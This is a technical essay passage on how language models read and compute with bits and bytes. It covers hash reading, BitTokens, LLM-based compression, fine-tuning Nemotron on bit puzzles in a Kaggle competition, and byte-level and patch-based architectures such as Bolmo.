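The second comparison is good evidence that training matters, but neither comparison rules out an effect of tokenization. QwQ might do even better if it received single digits. The two Llama models were also small, with one and eight billion parameters. Qwen2.5-7B had a higher average score than the larger one on all four algorithms, and that difference could come from tokenization, training or both. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier and have at most 33 billion parameters, so the scores don't indicate what the best current models can do.

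### Remembering a hash and computing one

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short, fixed-length string of bits, which programs use to check whether a file has changed. With a well-designed hash function, changing one letter of the text changes about half the bits of the result. The MD5 hash of *hello*, in hexadecimal, is 5d41402abc4b2a76b9719d911017c592.

Even reading this string is awkward for a token model. Every two digits stand for a byte, so the first five bytes are 5d, 41, 40, 2a and bc. GPT-4's rule for letters and digits splits those ten characters into 5, d, 414, 02 and abc, and the last three pieces each mix digits from two different bytes.

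*StringLLM* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gave models finished hashes and asked questions that require reading them but no hashing, such as where the characters *dc* first occur. GPT-4o answered 48.9% correctly with no special instructions, 52.0% when told to reason step by step and 68.0% when told to write a program. People working by hand got 95.7%. These scores are two years old, but they show that a model can fail at a task about hashes even when the task requires no computation on bits.

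Computing a hash is much harder. MD5 puts even a short text through 64 sequential steps, each of which mixes 32-bit numbers and passes the result to the next. To do this in a single forward pass, a model with 64 layers would have to complete an average of one step per layer. A model that immediately gives the right hash for *hello* is more likely to have memorized it than computed it, because that hash appears on many web pages.

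*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to test whether models know when they need a tool. The easy questions ask for MD5 or SHA-1 hashes of well-known short strings. The medium ones use phrases less likely to appear in training data. The hard ones use five altered hash functions, with names such as MURMUR_CUSTOM, without explaining how the functions work.

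Without tools, six models answered an average of 69.4% of the easy questions, 54.4% of the medium ones and 15.5% of the hard ones. These figures cover 18 kinds of task, including arithmetic and general knowledge, and Sun and colleagues don't give separate results for hashes. A model can't compute a function without a description of it, so the hard hash questions test whether the model detects that information is missing. A test of computation would state the altered function in full and let the model work through it. A correct answer would then be unlikely to come from memory.

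### A number's bits in one token

In the examples so far, the model receives text and has to recover the bits before it can use them. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) removes that step for numbers. Its method, BitTokens, replaces each number in a text with one token whose vector contains the number's bits.

They use the standard 64-bit format in which computers store numbers with a fractional part. One bit s gives the sign, eleven bits give an exponent E, and 52 bits give the digits after the point. If f is the whole number that those 52 bits form in binary, the value is

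$$(-1)^s \times 2^{E-1023} \times \left(1 + \frac{f}{2^{52}}\right)$$

For example, 178 is 10110010 in binary, or 1.0110010 × 2⁷. Its sign bit is 0, and its exponent field is 7 + 1023 = 1030, or 10000000110. The remaining 52 bits are 0110010 followed by 45 zeros.

Each bit sets one coordinate of the token's vector to 1 or −1. The vector also contains the bits of 1/178, which makes division easier to learn. To write a number, the model predicts all 64 bits at once, and a program converts them back into decimal digits.

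A model with an ordinary token for 178 has to learn the number's bits in training. With BitTokens, the network receives each bit in a fixed place in the number's embedding. The bits don't have their own positions in the sequence, so they aren't native input in the strict sense, but the network doesn't have to infer them.

Putting the bits in one vector may also help with computation, because a layer's MLP can combine all the coordinates without the averaging that makes parity hard for attention. Chiang and Cholak note that researchers showed in 1986 that a simple network without attention can learn parity for strings of a fixed length. Kreitner and colleagues didn't test parity or XOR as tasks, but arithmetic uses such operations. For instance, the sign bit of a product is the XOR of the factors' sign bits.

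The BitTokens experiments used small GPT-2-style models trained from scratch on text and on 30 million examples of each number task, with numbers of up to 15 significant digits. The model with BitTokens became nearly perfect at comparing, adding, multiplying and dividing numbers, with no loss in its ability to predict ordinary text. It did better overall than models that received numbers as single digits or in groups of three digits.

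It also beat an earlier single-token method called FoNE, which encodes a number as a set of angles, like the hands of several clocks. Two numbers can be added by adding their angles, but multiplication has no equally simple method. The FoNE model learned addition but struggled with multiplication and division.

All the models, with or without BitTokens, had trouble with powers and standard deviations, which take several operations in a row. For averages of several numbers, the models that wrote one digit or group of digits at a time did better than those using BitTokens. Kreitner and colleagues suggest that these models benefit from using a separate forward pass for each part of the answer, while a model using BitTokens has to produce the whole number in one pass.

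The potential savings in reasoning tokens are large. Kreitner and colleagues also tested eight leading models of 2025, including GPT-5. On multiplication, division and harder calculations, the models that did well needed 5,000 to 30,000 reasoning tokens per problem. Models with little or no reasoning got at most about 60% of the leading digits right.

Kreitner and colleagues haven't tried BitTokens in a large model. A practical system would also need a way to decide which digits in a text to treat as numbers. BitTokens encode only a number's value, so 0178 and 178 become identical, which would be a problem for serial numbers or typed strings of bits.

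### Images and sound as text

Before BitTokens, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used language models to compress data in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, and found that models trained mostly on text could predict the bytes of images and sound surprisingly well.

Any model that predicts the next symbol can do this with the help of arithmetic coding. The coder spends about

$$-\log_2 p$$

bits on a symbol to which the model gave probability p. A symbol with a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and one with a probability of 1/128 costs seven. The better the predictions, the smaller the file. The decompressor runs the same model, so it can reverse the process exactly.

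The main model was Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepMind had trained on text. Since it accepted only text, Delétang and colleagues had to convert the other data into text characters. They cut greyscale images into patches of 2,048 pixels, with one byte for the brightness of each pixel. They then removed the last bit of every byte and stored it separately, because basic text characters have codes only from 0 to 127. A pixel with the value 178, or 10110010 in binary, became 1011001, which is 89, the code for the letter Y. They reduced sound samples to one byte each and converted them in the same way.

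The model's tokenizer then grouped the resulting letters and symbols into tokens, as it would with any other text. The table shows the compressed size as a percentage of the original, counting the separately stored bits but not the model. PNG is a standard format for images and FLAC for sound.

| Compressor | Images | Speech | Wikipedia text | Random bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla 70B | 48.0% | 21.0% | 8.3% | 100.8% |
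| Llama 2 7B | 53.4% | 23.1% | 8.9% | 103.2% |
| PNG | 58.5% | 32.2% | 42.9% | 100.0% |
| FLAC | 61.9% | 30.9% | 89.5% | 107.8% |
| gzip | 70.7% | 36.4% | 32.3% | 100.0% |
| Small model trained only on Wikipedia | 215.8% | 228.2% | 17.0% | 224.0% |

Chinchilla compressed images and speech better than the specialized formats did. The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech, than its results table does. As expected, the model couldn't compress random bytes, which have no pattern to predict.

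Compressed to 48.0% of its original size, an image takes 3.84 bits per pixel. The researchers stored one of each pixel's eight bits separately, so Chinchilla compressed the other seven to an average of 2.84 bits. That is about as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely brightness values, out of a possible 128.

Predicting bytes this well is much easier than manipulating them. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, so a model can do well by predicting letters like those it has just received. It can learn from the earlier part of a patch that X and Z often follow Y, without any information about the bits of these letters. Narrowing down the options is also enough to improve compression, whereas the result of an XOR is wrong if even one bit is wrong.

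A separate program did the arithmetic coding. When Maveli and colleagues asked models to do the coding themselves, the best one compressed only 27.6% of the texts correctly in five attempts, despite the generous scoring.

Chinchilla wasn't a practical compressor either, because the model takes up about 140 gigabytes and Delétang and colleagues used only one gigabyte of each kind of data. Learning to predict text in general also doesn't explain its results on images and speech. In the last row of the table, a small model with 3.2 million parameters, trained only on Wikipedia, compressed other Wikipedia text well but more than doubled the size of the images and speech. Delétang and colleagues attribute the larger models' results to their ability to pick up patterns from the data they are compressing. Models trained directly on the bytes of files don't need the data to be presented as text.

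## What fine-tuning on bit puzzles teaches a model

Tasks such as XOR, parity and compression specify the operation the model has to carry out. A bit puzzle gives only examples of inputs and outputs, so the model has to work out the operation before applying it.

In 2026 the chip company NVIDIA set puzzles of this kind in a public competition, the Nemotron Model Reasoning Challenge, on the contest website Kaggle. The 4,355 teams on the final leaderboard tried to improve the same open model, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, on nine types of puzzle. Bit puzzles made up about a sixth of the test. Because the model and its tokenizer were fixed, the results show what extra training alone can add. Two papers by competitors report very different scores on the bit puzzles and give conflicting conclusions about how much the model can learn.

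### The task and its limits

Each puzzle gives seven to ten eight-bit strings with their outputs and asks for the output of one more string. Patel (2026) explains in *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* that nearly every hidden rule combines up to three copies of the input, position by position, with each copy unchanged, shifted or rotated. A shift moves every bit some places to the left or right and fills the gap with zeros. A rotation also moves the bits, but puts those that drop off one end back on at the other.

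The prompt lists the operations a rule may use. Besides XOR, they include AND, which gives 1 only if both bits are 1, and majority, which gives the more common value among three bits.

An eight-bit input has 22 such copies: the original, seven left shifts, seven right shifts and seven rotations. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs String Matching, Backtracking, and Error Recovery*, estimate that each set of three copies allows 216 formulas, which gives

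$$\binom{22}{3} \times 216 = 1{,}540 \times 216 = 332{,}640$$

candidates for rules with three inputs. A computer can check these quickly, but a language model can't write them all out.

NVIDIA's *Lessons From the Leaderboard* describes the main restrictions. Teams could submit only a small adapter, a set of extra weights that the model loads on top of its own. For each table of weights W that the adapter changes, the model uses

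$$W' = W + BA$$

where B and A are much narrower tables. The rank, which is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, could be at most 32. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together contain 262,144. "Small" is relative, though, since one of Patel's adapters had about 880 million trainable numbers, or 2.7% of the model.

The model had to write its reasoning and answer within 7,680 tokens, without running any outside program. The answer also had to match exactly, so if the right output was 00011011, the grader rejected 11011, even though both represent the same number.

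The organizers generated the hidden test puzzles in the same way as the public training puzzles. Competitors could therefore get a good estimate of their test score from public puzzles they had kept out of training. But the test puzzles were only new examples of a familiar kind, so a high score doesn't show that the model can handle other tasks with bits.

### A worked puzzle

Agnihotri and colleagues publish the full reasoning for a puzzle whose rule is "shifted right by 3 AND shifted right by 5". The model receives only the input and output columns of this table, without the output in the last row.

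| Example | Input | Shifted right by 3 | Shifted right by 5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11001101 | 00011001 | 00000110 | 00000000 |
| 2 | 10010111 | 00010010 | 00000100 | 00000000 |
| 3 | 11000111 | 00011000 | 00000110 | 00000000 |
| 4 | 11010111 | 00011010 | 00000110 | 00000010 |
| 5 | 11110011 | 00011110 | 00000111 | 00000110 |
| 6 | 11101111 | 00011101 | 00000111 | 00000101 |
| 7 | 10100100 | 00010100 | 00000101 | 00000100 |
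| Question | 01000101 | 00001000 | 00000010 | 00000000 |

Two comparisons reveal most of the rule. The inputs in examples 2 and 4 differ only in their second bit, and the outputs differ only in their seventh, so the second input bit must affect the output bit five places to its right. The inputs in examples 3 and 4 differ only in their fourth bit, and again only the seventh output bit changes, three places to the right. The seventh output bit is 1 when both of these input bits are 1 and 0 when either is 0, which suggests AND.

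In the question, the two shifted copies have no 1 in the same position, so the answer is 00000000. This is also the most common output among the examples, so a model could get this puzzle right by guessing. Scores over hundreds of puzzles are more informative than a single answer.

### Training on the model's own solutions

Patel wrote a program that solved 98.9% of the public bit puzzles, then created written reasoning for the model to imitate. The table shows the results for three formats of this reasoning and for self-training, a different approach.

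| Training | Bit puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None | 8.0% |
| Hand-written reasoning, one bit at a time | 4.6% |
| Hand-written reasoning that names the copies and states the rule | 6.2% |
| Hand-written reasoning that reduces rules to two copies | 5.3% |
| Starting point for self-training | 52.6% |
| One round of self-training | 65.6% |
| Two rounds of self-training | 67.8% |

Patel blames the failures on the hand-written reasoning, which copied the bits and applied the rule correctly but stated the rule without showing how the examples led to it. Someone who already knows the answer can easily leave out the search for it. A model that imitates this text learns to state a rule but not how to find the right one.

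In self-training, the model tries to solve puzzles, a program discards the attempts with wrong answers, and the model trains on the rest. Patel argues that the model can learn to repeat the searches in these successful attempts because it was able to carry them out itself.

This explanation is plausible, but the scores don't fully establish it. The model already solved 52.6% of the puzzles before self-training, so self-training accounts for only the last 15 percentage points of the rise from 8.0%. Over the two rounds of self-training, the share of attempts that ran out of tokens also fell from 18.6% to 0.2%, so much of the gain may have come from finishing within the token limit rather than finding rules more reliably.

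The hand-written reasoning may also have failed because the model never started it. Some of it began with words such as "Bit" or "Group", whereas the base model usually begins with "I". When Patel supplied the start of such a text, the model continued it with 92% to 95% accuracy. When it had to start by itself, it began with its usual word and never used the format it had learned. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the procedure doesn't work.

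### What went wrong in 28 output bits

To see where the reasoning failed, Patel examined 28 wrong output bits in 12 of the model's attempts. In 21 cases the model chose the wrong rule although its format could have expressed the right one. It sometimes applied a shift one place too far along, for instance. The other seven bits needed a rule with three inputs, which the format couldn't express. None of the errors came from miscopying a bit or miscalculating an operation.

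This suggests that reading the bits wasn't the bottleneck, but the sample is small. Even if the 28 bits were independent, finding no copying errors among them would be compatible with such errors causing up to about 10% of all wrong bits. The 28 bits come from only 12 attempts, so the true uncertainty is greater.

Patel's later results, broken down by type of rule, also suggest that choosing the rule is the hard part. After self-training, the model solved 88.1% of puzzles whose rule used one copy of the input, 76.3% of those with two copies and 50.3% of those with three. All these puzzles use eight-bit strings, so the bits are equally easy to read in each group, but the number of possible rules grows with each added copy.

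### Comparing strings instead of trying formulas

Agnihotri and colleagues' method first finds which copies of the input affect the output, using the same kind of comparison as in the worked puzzle. It then uses the examples to look up the output for each combination of values, instead of searching for a formula.

The method treats every output bit as a separate row that also lists the values of all 22 copies at that position. The seven examples in the worked puzzle give 56 rows, six with the output 1 and fifty with the output 0. The procedure continues as follows:

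1. For each of the six rows with the output 1, it finds the most similar rows with the output 0. At least one of the values that differ must explain the change in output, so each comparison gives a clue.
2. It picks the copy that appears in the most clues. Here there are twelve clues, and "shifted right by 5" appears in nine of them.
3. It picks another copy to cover the remaining three clues. "Shifted right by 3" and "rotated left by 5" both appear in all three, and the method takes the first.
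4. It lists the output for each combination of the chosen copies and checks whether any combination has led to two different outputs. If so, the choice is wrong, and the method backtracks and tries another copy.

The tie in step 3 doesn't matter. The copy shifted right by 5 is always 0 in the first five positions, and the other two copies are identical in the last three, so both choices give the same answer for every input.

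The result is a truth table:

| Shifted right by 3 | Shifted right by 5 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

This table describes AND completely, but the model never needs to name the operation. To answer the question, it looks up the eight pairs of values in turn and finds only zeros. With three copies, it has to choose among at most 1,540 sets instead of 332,640 formulas.

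Agnihotri and colleagues generated new puzzles, wrote out this procedure for each one and fine-tuned the model on the results. The model then solved 96.1% of 1,602 competition puzzles, close to the 98.6% that an ordinary program solved using the same method. The program failed on 22 puzzles. In six of these, the question needed a combination of values that the examples didn't contain. In the other 16, more than one rule fitted the examples.

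According to Patel's figures, the competition's public training set contains 1,602 bit puzzles. The model had trained only on generated puzzles at that point, so its score doesn't come from memorizing these. Agnihotri and colleagues then trained it on the competition's own data to improve its overall score. Its accuracy on bit puzzles fell to 94.6%, even though that data presumably included the same puzzles. They think the less structured reasoning in the new data made the model backtrack for longer. The model's procedure evidently wasn't yet stable enough to stay as accurate after a short period of other training.

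### How the tokenizer splits the bits

Agnihotri and colleagues attribute part of their success to giving each bit its own token. They write that a tokenizer might split 10100011 into 1010, 00 and 11, which would make it hard to compare strings position by position. They couldn't change how the model received the puzzle, so they used a script to replace every string of bits in the training data's written reasoning with single-digit tokens. This was meant to teach the model to write one bit per token.

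But Patel measured how Nemotron's tokenizer splits text and found that it already makes each digit one token, so an eight-bit string is always eight tokens. The three-part split above doesn't happen with this model, and the script should have made no difference to plain strings of bits.

Their experiments couldn't have detected a benefit from single-digit tokens, because the only comparison they report is between different training data, and both cases used these tokens. To measure the tokens' effect, they would have had to train a second model on the same reasoning with the bits grouped.

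Giving each digit its own token is a sensible idea. *Number Cookbook* (2024) compared tokenizers that group one, two or three decimal digits by training models with 0.9 billion parameters on addition and multiplication. Single digits worked best, especially on numbers longer than those in training. Larger models handled grouped digits better than smaller models did, but grouping was never clearly better than single digits. Nemotron already read each digit as a separate token before any fine-tuning, yet it solved only 8.0% of the bit puzzles. Its improvement in this competition came from what it learned to do with the bits.

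Giving each bit its own token also makes answers long. A table of 64 rows and 22 copies contains 1,408 bits, and the model needs a token for each one it writes out. Its answers averaged 5,039 tokens, and 30 of its 62 errors occurred because it ran out of tokens.

### Feedback that the model has to write itself

Step 4 of the method requires checking the chosen copies against every row. Agnihotri and colleagues didn't want the model to spend its training on learning these checks. They had a program write the results into the training texts, as if an outside judge had supplied them, and then excluded those results from the training objective:

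$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here P is the probability the model gives token xᵢ after all the tokens before it. The value of mᵢ is 1 for the model's proposals and its reactions to feedback, and 0 for the feedback. Training therefore teaches the model to respond to feedback but never directly rewards it for writing correct feedback.

NVIDIA confirms that teams couldn't run external programs during the competition's evaluation, so the model had to write the feedback itself and then respond to it. Agnihotri and colleagues don't explain how the model learned to do this.

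The model may have learned from the final truth table in each solution, which has nearly the same format as the feedback and which the mask, as described, doesn't cover. Many puzzles also don't require a reliable check. In 1,295 of the 1,574 attempts analysed, the model never backtracked, so it could have written "no collisions" every time without changing the result.

The checks seem to be partly formulaic. Both published training texts report that a "64-row" check succeeded, but one puzzle has 56 rows and the other has 80. In the second text, the feedback also rejects a set of three copies that fits all the examples, because a smaller set exists. The smaller set hasn't yet appeared in the text at that point, so a model writing its own feedback would have to guess that there is one.

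Patel found the same weakness on another type of puzzle in the competition, in which symbols stand for the digits of a sum. The model did the arithmetic correctly on almost every line but often drew the wrong conclusion from it. On one line, it wrote a digit that matched the target and then stated that none matched. On one type of line, the arithmetic was always right, but the conclusion followed from it only 16.5% of the time. According to Patel, the model learned the conclusions as fixed phrases because they were always true where they appeared in the training texts.

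Agnihotri and colleagues count 83 puzzles in which the model backtracked more than five times, and take this as proof that it used the checks to guide its search. Backtracking alone doesn't prove this, because a model that made up a collision would backtrack too. The model's accuracy on difficult rules is stronger evidence. It backtracked at least once in 207 of the 567 attempts they classify as three-input puzzles, yet it got only about 6% of such puzzles wrong. It must therefore have recovered from most of its wrong proposals, which would be unlikely if its checks were arbitrary. Comparing each check with the actual rows would show how accurate the checks are.

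### The supposed ceiling on three-input rules

Patel's self-trained model solved about half the puzzles with three inputs, and extra training on such puzzles didn't help. Patel concluded that no written procedure this base model could carry out would solve more than about half of them. The results of Agnihotri and colleagues contradict this.

| Copies in the rule | Patel, after self-training | Agnihotri and colleagues, generated puzzles only | Agnihotri and colleagues, after further training |
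|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| 2 | 76.3% | 97.9% | 98.4% |
| 3 | 50.3% | 93.8% | 88.6% |
| All puzzles | 67.8% | 96.1% | 94.6% |

The two experiments are fairly comparable. They used the same base model, adapter type and token limit, and their test puzzles came from the same source, though Patel used only 500. Three-input rules made up about a third of the puzzles in each test. The 50% limit therefore came from Patel's procedure, not from the model.

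Which difference mattered most is less clear, because neither paper tests them one at a time. String matching needs fewer candidates, derives its clues directly from the examples and replaces formulas with truth tables. The model also wrote longer answers, averaging 5,039 tokens, compared with a median of 3,783 for one of Patel's adapters.

The higher score still fits part of Patel's theory that a model can learn a procedure if each step follows from what it has already written. When Patel tested this on the symbol puzzles by revealing which symbol stood for which digit, accuracy rose from 3% to 57%, but revealing the digits for only half the symbols barely helped. The clues in the string-matching method help in a similar way, because they indicate which copies to try before the model starts guessing.

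Patel's title states the theory's stronger claim, that models can't learn a search by imitating it. Patel limits this claim to puzzles like the symbol puzzles, where nothing visible hints at the hidden assignment. In bit puzzles, similar inputs with different outputs provide such hints. The model's successful backtracking suggests that it can learn at least a short search when it has these hints.

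### The winners' catalogue

The competition's winning team solved 92% of the hidden test across all nine puzzle types, compared with a median of 85%. According to Patel, they did this by moving most of the search out of the model's reasoning. A program worked out the possible rules in advance, and the model memorized them during fine-tuning.

For bit puzzles, the catalogue had 5,238 entries. Each entry is a sequence of eight small rules, one for each output bit. In this form, the rule from the worked puzzle looks like this:

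| Output bit | Rule |
|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | always 0 |
| 6 | input bit 1 AND input bit 3 |
| 7 | input bit 2 AND input bit 4 |
| 8 | input bit 3 AND input bit 5 |

The model first looks for a rule that fits each output bit separately. It then finds the catalogue entry that differs from these eight rules in the fewest places, and checks it against the examples. Using the catalogue can correct mistakes. Suppose the model gets the right rules for output bits 1 to 7 but gets input bit 3 AND input bit 4 for output bit 8. No single combination of shifted copies produces all eight rules, because the input positions should move by one from each output bit to the next. The nearest valid entry restores input bit 5 in the rule for output bit 8.

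The winners also wrote bits in hexadecimal to save tokens. To find the rule for one output bit, the model has to compare that bit's values across all the examples. With eight examples, these values form a column of eight bits, such as 00011010, which is 1A in hexadecimal. The binary form takes eight tokens in Nemotron's tokenizer, while the hexadecimal form has only two characters. NVIDIA reports that the second- and third-place teams also shortened their reasoning, with methods that included hexadecimal and a mix of hexadecimal and binary.

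Hexadecimal hides the individual bits, which Agnihotri and colleagues wanted to make visible. The winners' success shows that a model can solve many such puzzles without writing every bit as a separate token. It doesn't show which notation is better, because the 92% covers all types of puzzle and the two methods differ in much more than notation. Agnihotri and colleagues finished seventh overall but report the highest score of any team on bit puzzles.

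With eight-bit inputs, each catalogue entry covers 256 possible questions, so the model can't just look up the answer. It still has to identify the right entry from the examples and apply it to a new string. But it no longer has to discover how bits can move and combine, because the catalogue already contains those possibilities. NVIDIA presents this as a general lesson, saying that teams did well when they separated what the model should remember from what it should work out for each puzzle.

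### Whether this counts as understanding bits

The case that the model understands these puzzles is based on what it can do with new ones. After training with the string-matching method, it can work out which parts of an unfamiliar input matter, describe the rule in a truth table and apply it to a new string. A truth table fully specifies a rule of this kind, so a model that fills one in correctly from the examples has found the rule even if it never names the operation. People normally credit a student with understanding such puzzles even if the student learned the method from a textbook.

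Patel's error analysis adds some support. In failed attempts, the model copied and combined bits correctly but chose the wrong rule. One would expect this kind of mistake from a solver that can handle bits but has difficulty with the puzzle.

The first argument against it is that the task is narrow. Every string has eight bits, almost every rule combines at most three of the same 22 copies, and the training puzzles follow the same pattern as the test. People designed the string-matching procedure and the catalogue, so the model didn't have to discover the structure of the problem. The model could also solve the puzzles without knowing anything else about bits. The string 01000101 has the value 69 and is the UTF-8 code for the letter E, but neither fact helps solve a puzzle. The puzzles would work just as well with any two symbols in place of 0 and 1.

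Neither paper tests whether the skill carries over to longer strings, other symbols, new types of rules, related tasks such as calculating the parity of a string, or answers without written reasoning. As with spelling, such tests would help distinguish a general skill from a narrow routine.

Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, ran an experiment similar to the test with other symbols, but on different models and without fine-tuning. They gave Qwen3 language models up to 128 examples of a hidden rule on eight-bit strings. In each trial, they replaced 0 and 1 with two random digits, such as 7 and 3, and left out the arrows that normally separate inputs from outputs. Qwen3 models give every digit its own token, so they received each bit separately.

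The largest model, Qwen3-14B, got only about 35% of the answers right across 100 rules, even with 128 examples. It did almost perfectly when the output was always the same, but its accuracy fell below 20% when four input bits affected the output. It also had trouble with rules that people find trivial. It got one of eight trials right when it only had to copy the input, and none of eight when it had to flip every bit.

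These failures depended on how the task was presented. The Qwen3 models easily learned to copy a string when arrows and line breaks separated the examples. When Breslow and colleagues used actual 0s and 1s, accuracy rose sharply, which they attribute to the many bit strings in the models' training text. Much of these models' ability with bits therefore seems to depend on familiar symbols and formats. A fine-tuned Nemotron model might do better, since it has practised a procedure that works equally well when 7 and 3 replace 0 and 1. It might also fail if it learned to apply the procedure only to 0s and 1s.

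Testing longer strings would require a higher token limit as well as new puzzles. A string of n bits has 3n − 2 copies, so 16 bits have 46 copies instead of 22. With eight examples, the full table would grow from 1,408 bits to 5,888. Writing it out would use most of the 7,680-token limit before the search began. If the model failed under the competition's rules, it might have run out of tokens, so the failure wouldn't show that it had learned only an eight-bit routine.

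The evidence so far supports only the claim that fine-tuning taught the model a reliable written procedure for one family of bit puzzles. This is more than memorizing answers, because the model can use the procedure on new inputs. To show that it understands bits in general, the model would have to pass at least some of the missing tests. The results also give no evidence that fine-tuning improved what the network can compute on bits in a single forward pass, because the model wrote thousands of tokens before answering.

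## Models that take bytes as input

A byte model gives each byte of the text its own position in the input instead of merging bytes into larger tokens. The three r's in "strawberry" therefore reach the network as three separate 114s, the byte value of "r". *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray et al., 2025) points out that the usual name for such models, "tokenizer-free", isn't quite accurate, because they use UTF-8 as a tokenizer, with the 256 possible bytes as its vocabulary.

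In late 2025, according to the same paper, all the leading language models still used multi-byte tokens. The main obstacle has been cost.

### What single bytes cost

Qwen3.8-27B's tokens average 4.35 bytes of English, so the same text takes up more than four times as many positions when each byte has its own. The network runs its layers at every position, which makes most of the work at least four times larger. Attention grows faster, because it compares each position with itself and every earlier one. For n positions, that makes

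$$\frac{n(n+1)}{2} \approx \frac{n^2}{2}$$

comparisons. A text of 1,000 tokens needs about 500,000 of them in each attention head. The same text as 4,000 bytes needs about 8 million, or 16 times as many. A byte model also needs a separate forward pass for every byte it writes.

A byte model saves parameters on its vocabulary. *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019) describes a 40-layer byte transformer with 836 million parameters, only 66,000 of which are byte embeddings. But this saving doesn't make up for the longer sequences. *SpaceByte* (2024) found that a plain byte transformer could need roughly ten times as much training computation as a token model to perform equally well.

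ByT5, from 2022, was an early model of this plain kind. According to *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026), it showed that byte transformers learn well from limited data but take longer to train and need much more computation to run. MambaByte, from 2024, replaced attention with a state-space model, which keeps a fixed-size summary of the text so far and updates it at every byte. As *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) explains, this makes the amount of computation proportional to the length of the text, but the whole network still has to run once per byte.

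### Pooling bytes into patches

Other designs run most of the network less often. They group neighbouring bytes into patches and give each patch one position in the main layers. Zheng, Bashlovkina and colleagues (2026), in *Scratchpad Patching*, describe the steps that most of these models share:

1. A small network, the encoder, runs over every byte and produces a vector that also reflects the bytes before it.
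2. A rule divides the bytes into patches, and the model pools the vectors in each patch into one.
3. The main network, which has most of the parameters, runs once per patch.
4. The model passes the main network's outputs back to the byte positions and adds them to the encoder's vectors.
5. Another small network, the decoder, predicts the next byte at every position.

The best-known designs differ mainly in how they divide the text.

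| Design | Where a patch ends |
|---|---|
| MegaByte (2023) | After a fixed number of bytes |
| SpaceByte (2024) | At spaces and similar characters |
| Byte Latent Transformer (2024) | Where the next byte is hard to predict |
| H-Net (2025) | Where a trained part of the network places a boundary |

Fixed patches ignore the content. With four bytes per patch, "a ripe strawberry" becomes *a ri*, *pe s*, *traw*, *berr* and *y*.

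The Byte Latent Transformer uses a separate small byte model to measure how uncertain the next byte is. If that model gives byte value b the probability p_b, the uncertainty, or entropy, is

$$H = -\sum_{b=0}^{255} p_b \log_2 p_b$$

The entropy of the next-byte prediction is zero when the next byte is certain, one bit when two bytes are equally likely and eight bits when all 256 are. It is close to zero after "strawberr" and usually much higher after a space. A new patch starts wherever the entropy exceeds a chosen threshold, so predictable stretches form long patches and the main network runs more often where the text is hard to predict.

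H-Net uses a component called a router to score each byte as a possible boundary. Developers train the router together with the rest of the network, so H-Net doesn't need a separate model for this step. Minixhofer and colleagues report that both designs have matched token models trained with the same total computation.

Patches have a drawback of their own. The main network can't process a patch until its last byte has arrived. If xₙ is the encoder's vector for byte n, and z_ℓ is the main network's output for the patch ℓ that contains it, the decoder receives

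$$u_n = \begin{cases} x_n + z_{\ell-1} & \text{before the last byte of the patch} \\ x_n + z_{\ell} & \text{at the last byte} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the model has written *traw* and is now writing *berr*. Until the model reaches the final r, the main network has processed nothing after *traw*, and only the two small networks can use the new letters. Zheng and colleagues call this patch lag, and it gets worse as patches get longer.

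They reduce it with scratchpads. When the next byte is hard to predict, the model pools the part of the patch it has so far, runs the main network on it, and uses the result for the next few bytes before discarding it. To test this, they trained models with about two billion parameters on the same 400 billion bytes. The table shows average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Computation per byte, compared with plain bytes | Accuracy |
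|---|---|---|
| Plain bytes | 100% | 54.1% |
| Ordinary tokens | 24% | 55.9% |
| Patches of four bytes | 32% | 52.9% |
| Patches of four bytes, with scratchpads | 48% | 56.2% |
| Patches of eight bytes | 22% | 52.2% |

The plain byte model did worse than the token model despite using four times the computation. Four-byte patches with scratchpads did about as well as the token model but used twice the computation. Scratchpads also raised the score for 16-byte patches from 48.0% to 54.2% and greatly reduced the differences between the four ways of placing boundaries. The amount of computation at difficult bytes therefore seems to matter more than exactly where the boundaries fall.

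In models that use patches, the encoder and decoder have a position for every letter, but the main network doesn't receive individual bytes. It receives one pooled vector for the patch *berr*. Unlike an ordinary token embedding, this vector is computed from the letters, as a Kronecker embedding is, so the model doesn't have to memorize each patch's spelling.

### Converting a token model to bytes

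Minixhofer and colleagues suggest that byte models haven't caught on because researchers usually train them from scratch and compare them with token models they also trained from scratch. Meanwhile, the leading token models keep improving through better data and post-training. Their model, Bolmo, starts from a finished token model, Olmo 3 7B, so it can build on those improvements. The conversion used 39.3 billion tokens of text, less than 1% of a typical training budget.

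Bolmo keeps Olmo's transformer as its main network and adds small recurrent networks before and after it. It also reuses the old token embeddings. The vector for each byte is

$$e_i = E_{\text{byte}}(x_i) + E_{\text{token}}(s_i)$$

where sᵢ is the longest token in Olmo's vocabulary that ends at byte i. If the vocabulary contains *berry*, the y at the end of "strawberry" receives the embedding for y plus the one for *berry*. Even the input to this byte model therefore contains information from tokens.

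To reuse the main network, Bolmo should divide text much as Olmo's tokenizer did, but where that tokenizer ends a token depends on the text that follows. For example, a token ends after the r in "Hello Wor!" but not in "Hello World!". A rule based only on earlier bytes can't tell these cases apart, so Bolmo's boundary predictor also uses the following byte when it processes a prompt. When Bolmo generates text, that byte doesn't exist yet, so the model predicts the boundaries along with the bytes.

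Bolmo first learns to reproduce Olmo's behaviour, and then all its parts are trained together. It scored 16.5 percentage points higher on science and technology tasks than a Byte Latent Transformer of similar size. It also did much better than Olmo on character tasks, though some of that gain may come from its training data, which included exercises modelled on the character benchmark CUTE.

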